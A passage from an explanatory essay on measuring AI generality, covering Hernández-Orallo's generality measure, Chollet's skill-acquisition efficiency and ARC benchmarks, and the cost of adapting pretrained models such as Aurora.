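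The formula doesn't use the domain labels, so a system that got a random tenth of the answers right in every domain would have the same curve and generality as the specialist. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to leave the labels out because the grouping of problems into tasks is arbitrary. In their example, two systems both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first looks more general because it scores similarly on all six, while the second fails two completely. But sorting the individual problems by difficulty shows that the second system solves the easy ones consistently and fails the hard ones, while the first is inconsistent at every level of difficulty and fails one type of problem throughout.

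Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had earlier used a simpler formula, the reciprocal of the summed variances in a system's results at each level of difficulty. It would give infinite generality to a system that solved all the hardest problems and none of the easy ones, because its results never vary within a level. The 2021 formula gives such a system the lowest generality possible for its capability.

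Because spread has units, generality scores from tests with different difficulty scales aren't comparable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore also define normalised generality, which runs from −1 to +1. If the difficulties run from 0 to *q*, it works out as:

$$\gamma = \pm\sqrt{\left|\,1 - \frac{S^2}{\Psi\,(q-\Psi)}\right|}$$

The sign is positive when the fraction is below 1. A system that solves everything up to some level gets +1, one whose success doesn't depend on difficulty gets 0, and one that solves only the hardest problems gets −1. With difficulties from 0 to 10, the three systems in the table score 1, 0.94 and 0.

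### Tests on people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to results from a wide range of tests, most of which other researchers had already run. The last column gives the correlation between capability and normalised generality across the subjects of each test.

| Test | Subjects | Source of difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
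|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Structure of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the pattern | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising objects | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | Number of smells | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Identifying irises | 419 classifiers | Similar flowers of other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
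| Identifying irises | The same classifiers | Depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Two chess championships | 12 and 9 programs | Opponents' final scores | 0.41 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| Atari games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | Comparison with the human | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Atari games | The same subjects | Ranking of the subjects | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Video games from a general-play contest | 23 AI systems | Ranking of the systems | 0.78 | 0.02 |
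| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Ranking of the orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate cognition battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | A reference distribution | 0.91 | 0.14 |

In nine of the thirteen cases (counting the chess championships separately) the correlation is between −0.2 and 0.2, so a subject's generality is hard to predict from its capability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also cite these figures as evidence against Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the hypothesis that the general factor in human test scores is weaker among abler people. If the law applied to their measure, abler subjects would be less general, but only one of the two iris analyses clearly shows that.

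The letter series give the clearest individual examples. Each problem shows a sequence of letters with one to fill in, and two of the programs look for regular steps through the alphabet. These two programs reached high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people because they missed simple series that followed other kinds of rule. In the mazes, where people had to find a route that collects as many dots as possible, about 13% of participants had negative generality, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones.

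The exceptional figure of 0.92 for object recognition is probably an artefact. It comes from only eight groups, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that the images covered a narrow range of difficulty. A group that did well on nearly all of them would have a high, compact curve and so score well on both measures.

A low generality score could mean that the subjects are specialised or that the difficulty labels are wrong. The rats had to pick out a new smell from up to 72, and their success hardly depended on how many they had to remember. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take this as evidence against the theory that the task measures a fixed memory capacity, rather than as evidence that rats are specialists. Difficulty labels can also make generality scores in rankings too high. If the evaluator calls a problem hard because most of the subjects failed it, the average curve will slope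 downwards almost by construction, which may partly explain the high generality scores near the bottom of the table.

Each test also covers a fairly limited kind of problem. A high score on the mazes shows that a person performs evenly on mazes, but not whether they can do anything else.

### Weak systems and large pools

A system that solves nothing has an area of zero and a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite. Very weak systems can look extremely general for the same reason. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), an earlier report on the measure, gives scores for the nine programs in a 2015 chess championship. The least capable program (0.62) had the highest generality (2.28), while the most capable (7.25) had a generality of 0.64.

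Even more strangely, adding problems that a specialist can't solve can make it look more general. The specialist in the earlier table solves everything in its domain up to difficulty 10. If the pool contains only that domain, the specialist's generality is infinite. If the domain makes up half the pool, its generality is 0.2, which seems right. But the score rises to 0.33 when the domain is a tenth of the pool and to about 1 when it is a hundredth, because the specialist's spread shrinks as its capability falls towards zero.

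Normalised generality avoids this fault, since the specialist scores 0 whether its domain is a half or a hundredth of the pool, but the score depends on where the difficulty scale ends. If the scale runs to 10, the specialist with a tenth of the pool scores 0. If the evaluator adds problems that nobody can solve, the same specialist scores 0.73 on a scale that runs to 20 and 0.95 on one that runs to 100. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend including problems so hard that every subject fails them, which is sensible for finding where a curve ends but inflates this score.

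The choice of pool matters most for AlphaFold. An evaluator could test it only on proteins and rank their difficulty by how few related sequences are known, since AlphaFold relies on those sequences. If AlphaFold predicted nearly all the structures up to some level of difficulty and failed beyond it, it would count as almost perfectly general under the measure. GraphCast could also count as almost perfectly general on a pool of weather forecasts, with lead time as the difficulty. Hernández-Orallo recognises this problem and notes that AI systems can specialise in a test, so that they are general inside it but highly specialised outside it.

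### Where the difficulty comes from

The number of related sequences is a natural measure of difficulty for proteins, as lead time is for weather forecasts. Each measure works within its own domain, but a pool of tasks from several domains needs a common scale, and there is no obvious way to decide whether a five-day forecast is harder than a particular protein.

Hernández-Orallo suggests several measures of difficulty besides the features of the problem itself. An evaluator could use the failure rate of people or of a group of AI systems, the strength of the opponent in a contest, or the resources needed for a solution, such as memory, computing time, energy or data.

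The choice of difficulty scale can reverse AlphaFold's classification. On a human scale, all the protein problems are at the top, because people can't solve them unaided. Suppose they fill the range from 9 to 10 on a ten-point scale, and AlphaFold solves all of them and nothing easier. Its normalised generality is then −1, the lowest possible score. If the evaluator instead based difficulty on the failure rate of a group of AI systems, and most of them were copies of AlphaFold, the protein problems would become the easiest. They might then fill the range from 0 to 1, and AlphaFold would score +1. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that adding several copies of one odd system to a population can change the results for every system, so they prefer to take difficulty from the problems themselves.

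Another drawback of population-based difficulty is that a single order of difficulty doesn't describe a task well when weaker systems tend to do better on it than stronger ones. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo estimated the difficulty of 41 Atari games from the results of about 40 AI techniques and found four such games. One was Tennis, which came out as the most difficult game of all. Weaker techniques probably did better at Tennis because a player who never serves avoids losing points, so a very simple policy gets a tolerable score.

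Measuring difficulty by the resources a solution needs is the most principled choice, because a system with a fixed budget can then cover the most levels of difficulty by solving the least demanding problems first. One version uses Levin's *Kt*, which counts a solution's running time as well as its length. The result again depends on the reference machine, but Hernández-Orallo argues that the effect is milder than in universal intelligence, because changing the machine shifts a problem's difficulty by at most a constant. He concedes that two machines might still give very different scores. If the reference machine had a program like AlphaFold built in, protein problems would be among the easiest.

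Scores depend on the spacing of the difficulties as well as their order. Squaring every difficulty leaves the order unchanged, but the capabilities of the three systems in the earlier table, which were all 1, become 1, 2 and 10, with the specialist far ahead. Only the system that solves everything up to a fixed difficulty keeps its generality score, because its spread is zero on any scale. The choice of difficulty measure also mattered in the iris results, where the same 419 classifiers had a negative correlation between generality and capability with one measure and a slightly positive one with the other.

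### Common scales for written questions

Researchers have made progress towards common scales for written questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ADeLe, which rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Levels run from 0 to 5 or above, and a written guide describes each level with three examples. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

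Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample, and their agreed ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. That is good agreement, but it shows only that the ratings are consistent because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, there are no true levels to compare them with.

To find a model's ability on one scale, an evaluator keeps the questions rated at least as high on that scale as on any other, fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, and finds the difficulty level at which the curve reaches 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and its average score on the questions kept for that scale is 62%. If the evaluator repeated the hardest of these questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would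 remain 4.3.

An ability in this sense is close to capability in the 2021 paper. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures something similar with its time horizons, for which it plots success against the time a task takes people. ADeLe has the advantage of separating the kinds of demand, but it produces a profile of 18 abilities for each model, not a generality score. An evaluator could calculate the spread of each of the 18 curves to see how evenly the model handles questions that demand that ability.

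The scales predict fairly well which questions a model gets right, which makes them more convincing. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the version of the work published in *Nature* in 2026, the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. In a later note, the ADeLe Team gives GPT-4o a score of 0.882 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.851 for questions from unfamiliar tasks. These scores estimate how often the method gives a randomly chosen question that the model solved a higher chance of success than one it failed, and random guessing would score 0.5. The 88% figure is probably a score of this kind rather than the share of predictions that were correct.

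This work does not yet cover AlphaFold or GraphCast. The first version of ADeLe handles only text, and Zhou and colleagues selected abilities that apply to language models, so they left out hearing, for instance. Microsoft and the ADeLe Team mention multimodal systems and robots as possible extensions. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the ADeLe scales to choose small sets of questions, so that models can be evaluated on fewer of them.

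Specialists would be a problem for the method even if somebody wrote the adapters. ADeLe explains a failure by finding an ability that is below the level the question requires. AlphaFold would fail practically all of the 16,108 questions, so its scores for the 18 abilities would be close to zero. A question about a protein's structure would presumably get high ratings for natural science and spatial reasoning, so the method would predict that AlphaFold can't answer it, although predicting protein structures is the one thing AlphaFold does extremely well. The profile works for language models because their abilities carry over from one task to another, which AlphaFold's don't.

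### Verdict on the four systems

Each of the three specialist systems could look almost perfectly general on its own kind of problem. An invented example shows how the formulas treat a mixed pool of problems. Suppose there are ten domains of equal size, with difficulty measured on a fair common scale from 0 to 10. Each system solves everything up to difficulty 8 in its own domains and nothing in the others. AlphaFold and GraphCast have one domain each, Aurora has three if its fine-tuned versions are included (weather, waves and air pollution), and Claude Fable 5.2 has six.

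| System | Capability | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GraphCast | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Aurora | 2.4 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Fable 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

Plain generality puts the four systems in the wrong order, with Fable 5.2 as the least general. It is only reliable for comparing systems with similar capabilities, which these four don't have. Normalised generality gets the order right, but the gaps are small, and all four systems would score 0 if the scale ended at 8. Capability, which is meant to measure something else, separates them best here because it rises with the number of domains.

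The measure also changes when a specialist improves in its own field. If AlphaFold improved from difficulty 8 to 10 on proteins, its generality would fall from 0.42 to 0.33 and its normalised generality from 0.47 to 0. At least the scores wouldn't rise, but AlphaFold's breadth would be unchanged.

Only Fable 5.2 could take the ADeLe questions as they are. Its curves might not show where its performance drops, because the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested are much older and the scales group together all questions at level 5 or above. If Fable 5.2 solves most of that group, the evaluator would need harder questions.

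## Skill-acquisition efficiency

Coverage, capability and evenness measure how a system performs but not how it came to perform that way. A system that learned ten skills, each from a few examples, gets the same score as one whose developers programmed all ten by hand.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone does not measure intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in their own knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He describes a lookup table that stores past situations with a good response to each, and answers a new situation with the response to the nearest stored one. With enough stored situations it could play any video game well, but it would be useless in a game it had no data for. OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play, beat top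 players, but within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that involve novelty.

### The learner and the program it produces

Chollet separates a learner, which he calls an intelligent system, from the skill programs it produces. For example, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the trained network for one game is a skill program.

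A task presents situations, scores the responses and returns feedback. During training, the learner revises its skill program after each piece of feedback. During evaluation, the final program responds to new situations without the learner's help. This account attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the learner. Deep Blue, for example, is a skill program, and the intelligence that produced it belonged to its engineers.

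### The formula

The definition combines scope, priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. The scope is the list of tasks, each with a value. The other three use Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. Let *S* be the shortest program that reaches the required skill on a task, and *A*<sub>0</sub> the learner before training. *K*(*S* | *A*<sub>0</sub>) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* with *A*<sub>0</sub> as its input.

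Priors are the share of the solution that the learner already contains:

$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid A_0)}{K(S)}$$

Irrelevant knowledge barely counts, so a system that knows a lot of history isn't penalised for it when it learns chess.

Experience is the relevant new information that the learner receives, added up over the steps of training:

$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)} \sum_t \Big[ K(S \mid A_t) - K(S \mid A_t, d_t) \Big]$$

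Here *A<sub>t</sub>* is the learner at step *t* and *d<sub>t</sub>* is the data it gets. Information counts as new until the learner absorbs it, so repeated examples add to a slow learner's total but not to a fast learner's.

Generalisation difficulty compares *S* with *S*<sub>train</sub>, the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations:

$$GD = \frac{K(S \mid S_{\text{train}}, A_0)}{K(S)}$$

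Generalization difficulty is zero if the shortest program that fits the training data also does well in the evaluation. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true", then has to label −0.1, which is also "true". The short rule "positive numbers are true" gets this wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than compressing the past, which is in tension with the preference for simple explanations in universal intelligence.

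The full formula is:

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p(C) \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

*T* runs over the tasks in the scope, *θ<sub>T</sub>* is the required skill, and *ω<sub>T</sub>* is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. *C* runs over the possible courses of training that bring the learner to that skill, and *p*(*C*) is the probability of each.

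An evaluator chooses *θ<sub>T</sub>* and *ω<sub>T</sub>* and can measure a program's skill by testing it, but nobody can calculate the formula's other terms. *P*, *E* and *GD* depend on *K*, which is uncomputable, and calculating *p*(*C*) would require the probability of every possible course of training. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and test design.

### Equal skill from unequal experience

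Suppose the shortest adequate solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and three systems all reach the required skill. Two of them start with 200 bits of the solution. Their training examples contain the other 800, but the shortest program that fits the examples lacks 400 bits that the evaluation requires. One of these two, the fast learner, absorbs each example the first time it sees it. The other, the slow learner, must see each example five times and absorbs a fifth of its content each time. The relevant information still new to it is 800 bits at the first showing, then 640, 480, 320 and 160, a total of 2,400. The third system's developer wrote the whole solution into it.

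| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Preprogrammed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors (*P*) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience (*E*) | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty (*GD*) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |

A test of skill would rank them equal. A system that starts with nearly the whole solution must score close to zero on skill-acquisition efficiency, because *GD* can't exceed 1 − *P* by more than a small constant.

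The formula measures efficiency, and breadth enters only through the scope. Chollet also describes a system's own scope, the valued tasks it can learn. Averaging over this scope would let a system that can learn only one task score very highly, so he requires a shared scope for comparisons. Tasks that a system can't learn then add zero, but the result is still an average, so a narrow strong learner and a broad weak one can get the same score.

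### Frozen specialists and their training procedures

Once trained, AlphaFold is a finished skill program. It predicts protein structures from sequences but doesn't produce programs for new tasks, so the measure doesn't apply to it. An evaluator could still score it as a learner that always produces the same program. Its priors for protein folding would then be about 1 and its generalisation difficulty about 0, so it would score about zero on that task, and it would fail to learn any other. Better protein predictions wouldn't change either result.

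The procedure that trained AlphaFold is a learner and could in principle have a score. It started with geometric facts that its designers built in, and it used an archive of structures that took laboratories decades to collect. The archive is vast experience by human standards, but its size doesn't prove that the procedure was inefficient, because the formula divides experience by the length of the solution, and the shortest good program for folding may be very long. A likelier source of inefficiency is that neural networks usually pass over the same data many times and learn a little each time, like the slow learner in the table.

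### Why Chollet ties the scope to people

Chollet concludes from the no-free-lunch theorems that every learner needs assumptions about its problems, and he rejects the idea of universal intelligence measured on a single absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but the fittest person alive couldn't function on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People find near-optimal short routes between a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

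An evaluator has to choose a scope of tasks, and Chollet argues that tasks relevant to humans are the only scope researchers can currently assess meaningfully. A fair test should also assume only knowledge that people are born with. For this he uses Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology in which infants start with basic assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and geometry. The test should avoid language, learned symbols and games that people may have practised.

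Weather forecasting matters to people but falls outside the test, because nobody can learn to fill in a global grid of a million points and Core Knowledge doesn't cover air pressure. The formula can still be applied to a scope of forecasting tasks. Within that scope, a procedure that matched GraphCast using ten years of past weather would be more efficient than GraphCast's own, which used 39, if their priors were similar. The comparison would be useful to meteorologists, but it wouldn't show whether either procedure could learn anything besides weather.

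Chollet acknowledges that people are bad at recognising intelligence in things unlike themselves, and mentions octopus camouflage. His choice of scope has the same limitation, which he defends as necessary for a test that researchers can build.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet built such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one task the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another it is to extend a diagonal line that rebounds off a red obstacle. The corpus has 1,000 unique tasks, and Chollet kept 200 of them private.

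An ARC score is the share of tasks solved, rather than a value calculated from the formula. The benchmark is designed to hold the formula's other terms steady with a stated list of priors, a few examples per task, and rules that the solver and its developers haven't seen. Chollet lists several weaknesses, including that he hadn't quantified the generalisation difficulty of the tasks.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format, but its tasks combine more steps of reasoning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds per task on the first version and about 300 seconds on the second. The best entry in the foundation's 2024 contest solved 53.5% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and the best entry in 2025 solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2.

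ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by trying things. For each level, the foundation takes a baseline number of actions from people who completed the level on their first attempt, divides it by the number the AI takes, and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous contest, equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency. The action count roughly measures experience, since it includes the moves spent exploring, but a system can do any amount of thinking between moves without lowering its score.

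Humans can solve 100% of the games in the sense that some people can finish each one, but a typical person wouldn't finish them all. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level.

| Model | Test conditions | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, no added software | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026, no added software | 0.4% |
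| GPT-5.4 | March 2026, no added software | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March and Astra scores are for the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what information carries over from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations.

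TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. It adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, so the memory arrangements mattered more than the amount of reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar argument about Sol. The two settings were retained reasoning and the compression of long conversations. These features aren't specific to ARC, so there is a reasonable case for counting them as part of the system. For comparing models, though, 62.7% is the fairer figure, because Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers can't use the adapter.

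ARC-AGI-3 scores also come from other sets of games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) distinguishes the contest, where programs play hidden games offline on one graphics processor for at most nine hours, from tests of commercial models on the public games with no time limit. Public scores are weak evidence, and to show this the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

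### Small models trained only for the puzzles

If ARC measures general intelligence, a system built only for ARC shouldn't do well on it. Two small neural networks from 2025 provide a test of this. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which is derived from HRM and has 7 million. TRM proposes an answer grid and revises it up to 16 times, updating an internal scratchpad before each revision.

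| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 with reasoning | 66.7% | 16.0% |

TRM beat several large language models of the time, though not the best. It trained from scratch on ARC puzzles and 160 similar ones, with 1,000 variants of each example made by recolouring, rotating, flipping and shifting the grids. Training took about three days on four graphics processors. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes several successors to TRM.

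A trained TRM is as narrow as AlphaFold. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate versions for Sudoku and mazes, and the design that did best at Sudoku, with 87.4% accuracy, solved no mazes. TRM also learns a separate code for each puzzle, which implies that it has to train on a test puzzle's examples before it can attempt to solve it.

That last detail weakens TRM as a counterexample to Chollet's definition. In his terms the learner is the training procedure, which learned three kinds of puzzle from small datasets, and its priors include its designers' knowledge that rotated and recoloured puzzles follow the same rules. TRM does undermine the inference from a good ARC score to broad ability. Chollet speculated that a human-level ARC solver could do roughly the range of tasks that people can, but warned that this might prove as wrong as the 1970s hope that a chess program would need general reasoning.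 TRM is well short of human level, so it doesn't refute him, but it shows that a system can get nearly halfway without any such range.

### Hidden tasks and limits on efficiency

TRM's scores come from public evaluation sets, which developers can study, and ARC Prize designed its later tests to prevent systems from specialising in this way. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and the hidden games are harder and deliberately different. The designers treat two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a version of the description-length rule for telling tasks apart. Random play must win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, and scoring squares the efficiency ratio, which penalises trial and error. The official leaderboard excludes systems specially prepared for the games.

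Some evidence suggests that these measures work. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three public games. On a variant of one game that they hadn't seen, it raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the score stayed at 0%, so tailored help evidently transfers unevenly. However, narrow systems could still score on hidden games. In a 2025 preview contest, a small network that learned which actions change the screen came first with 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly through informed search. The best frontier model scored 0.5% at the official launch, though on a different and larger set of games.

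A harder problem is training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate millions of them, check the answers automatically and train it on the successful reasoning, until the hidden puzzles are no longer meaningfully new to it. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two editions. While solving puzzles given as numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the cells by ARC's standard colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code.

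ARC Prize can exclude a system it knows was prepared for the test, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data. A score alone therefore doesn't show how much preparation contributed to it. The definition accounts for this, since training on similar tasks would raise a system's priors and lower its measured efficiency, but ARC has no way to measure priors and relies on the assumption that they are small.

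### Whether the scores predict anything

Even an uncontaminated score might not matter much in practice. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compare language models' results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and on tests of question answering, information extraction and coding. A model that does better on ARC doesn't necessarily do better on the others. They conclude that tests like ARC are poor guides to general competence.

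Their evidence is fairly thin: charts for a selection of models, with no correlation figure in the main text, and LMArena votes, which measure which answers people like. But the burden of proof is on ARC, and Chollet wrote in 2019 that he hadn't established that scores predict performance on other activities. The best evidence for ARC is that, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the first edition detected the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, before coding agents became widely useful. This is one episode, and the organisation that runs the test interpreted it afterwards.

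Dhar and colleagues want to replace intelligence with generality, which they define as expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This is the weighted average again, and they argue that an average can't distinguish systems that fail on easy problems from systems that fail on hard ones. They therefore add the reciprocal of spread, citing Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but use a different formula for spread, which measures how far a system's successes lie from their average difficulty. Under this formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 7 has a spread of about 5.3, where the original formula gives 0. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 has a spread of about 0.29, so it is rated about 18 times more general despite being much weaker.

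### Verdict on the four systems

The table treats each system first as a frozen model and then as a learner. For AlphaFold and GraphCast, the learner is the training procedure. For Aurora, it is the pretrained model plus fine-tuning, which can produce new skill programs for waves or air pollution. For Claude Fable 5.2, it is the model plus any worked examples in its prompt.

| System | Frozen model | Learner, on tasks people can learn | Learner, on scientific forecasting tasks |
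|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | None or 0 | About 0 | Above 0 for proteins only |
| GraphCast | None or 0 | About 0 | Above 0 for weather, perhaps other physical systems |
| Aurora | None or 0 | About 0 | Above 0 for several tasks |
| Fable 5.2 | None or 0 | Above 0 | About 0 without other models |

On Chollet's human scope, only Fable 5.2 scores above zero, as expected. No one can put numbers in the cells above zero. ARC can't supply them for the three specialists, because none accepts coloured grids and an adapter would have to do most of the solving. For Fable 5.2, the nearest guide is GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, which shows that a language model of this generation can, in many cases, learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people.

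The formula could also rank language models in an order that has little to do with breadth. If Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 on more data about law and medicine, the model would handle more tasks, but it would have stronger priors for those tasks, so its efficiency score on them would probably fall. A smaller model that knew less but learned quickly from examples could score higher while handling far fewer tasks.

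## Adaptation cost and few-shot transfer in pretrained models

Nobody can compute Chollet's formula, but an evaluator can count the training examples a model needs to learn a task. This approach also suits pretrained models, which can look narrow at release and then learn new tasks with a little more training.

*Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* explains that researchers often use the term "foundation model" for a large pretrained model that serves many different tasks. Latent generality is the breadth that such a model doesn't show as released but reaches after a small amount of adaptation. To measure it, an evaluator has to decide how much adaptation to allow.

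### Measuring the cost

The evaluator needs two training runs for each new task, one with the pretrained model and one without:

1. Choose target tasks, and state how far each one is from the data the model trained on.
2. Set a required score for each task and a budget of examples and computing.
3. Adapt the pretrained model, and record how many examples it needs to reach the score.
4. Start the same architecture (the network's design, without its trained parameters) from random parameters, and record how many examples it needs.

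An evaluator can adapt a model without changing it by describing the task in words (zero-shot prompting) or by also adding a few worked examples (few-shot prompting). Both methods are common, but they only work with models that accept instructions.

Another method is to freeze the model and train a small classifier to turn the model's features into answers. Features are the lists of numbers that the model's inner layers produce as they process an input.

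Fine-tuning goes further and trains the model's parameters, or extra ones. A popular economical version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large grid of parameters *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin grids, *A* and *B*:

$$Wx \;\rightarrow\; Wx + BAx$$

Here *x* is the input to that part of the network. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million parameters. If *A* is 8 by 1,000 and *B* is 1,000 by 8, fine-tuning adjusts only 16,000 parameters.

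Adaptation cost is what a trained model needs, in examples, compute or time, to reach a set performance on a new task. To compare tasks, the evaluator divides it by the cost of starting from scratch:

$$c = \frac{n_{\text{pretrained}}}{n_{\text{scratch}}}$$

Suppose the architecture, trained from scratch, needs 100,000 examples to learn each of two tasks. The pretrained model needs 1,000 for the task close to its training data, a ratio of 0.01. It needs 95,000 for the other, more distant task, a ratio of 0.95, so pretraining has barely helped. A ratio above 1 would mean pretraining made learning harder.

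One measure of latent generality is then the share of listed tasks with a ratio below some cutoff. A model with ratios of 0.01, 0.05, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.95 on five tasks has a latent generality of 40% with a cutoff of 0.1 and 60% with a cutoff of 0.25.

The ratio alone can mislead because it doesn't show how many examples a model needs. A model that needs 100,000 examples instead of ten million has a ratio of 0.01, and one that needs 90 instead of 100 has a ratio of 0.9, but someone with 500 examples could use only the second model. Evaluators should therefore report both counts as well as the ratio.

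### What Aurora learned before adaptation

Aurora is the best test case among the three specialists because its developers adapted it to several tasks and published most of the resources this took. Bodnar and colleagues pretrained it on a mixture of ERA5 (the record of past weather that GraphCast also learned from), climate simulations, and weather agencies' forecasts and analyses. An analysis is an agency's best estimate of the current weather, made by combining recent observations with an earlier forecast. Pretraining processed about 4.8 million snapshots, or roughly three passes through the data.

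Aurora's pretraining data covered temperature, wind, humidity and pressure, but not air pollutants or ocean waves. However, *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) lists data from the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), Europe's air-quality forecasting system, among the pretraining sources. Bodnar and colleagues' published inventory puts CAMS only in the fine-tuning data. If Aurora had already trained on pollution data, it would be relearning a task during fine-tuning rather than transferring to a new one.

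Adding climate simulations to ERA5 also reduced the error on nearly every group of weather variables, even when the test data came from ERA5. But the largest mixture of datasets Bodnar and colleagues tried did worse than the one they chose, and often worse than ERA5 alone. They suggest that some of the extra data was too coarse, or that the model needed longer training to learn from it.

### Adapting Aurora to four tasks

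The table shows how much training each adaptation took. A processor-step is one training step on one graphics processor, so 8 processors running for 1,000 steps make 8,000 processor-steps. Each total multiplies the number of processors by the number of steps that Bodnar and colleagues report. The totals are a rough guide to the computing required, because a step takes longer on some kinds of data than on others.

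| Adaptation | Snapshots of new data | Processor-steps | Share of pretraining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 58,930 | 792,000 | 31% |
| Ocean waves | 8,770 | 240,000 | 5% |
| Weather at 0.25° (also used for cyclones) | 8,770 | 324,000 | 7% |
| Weather at 0.1° | 10,230 | 300,000 | 6% |

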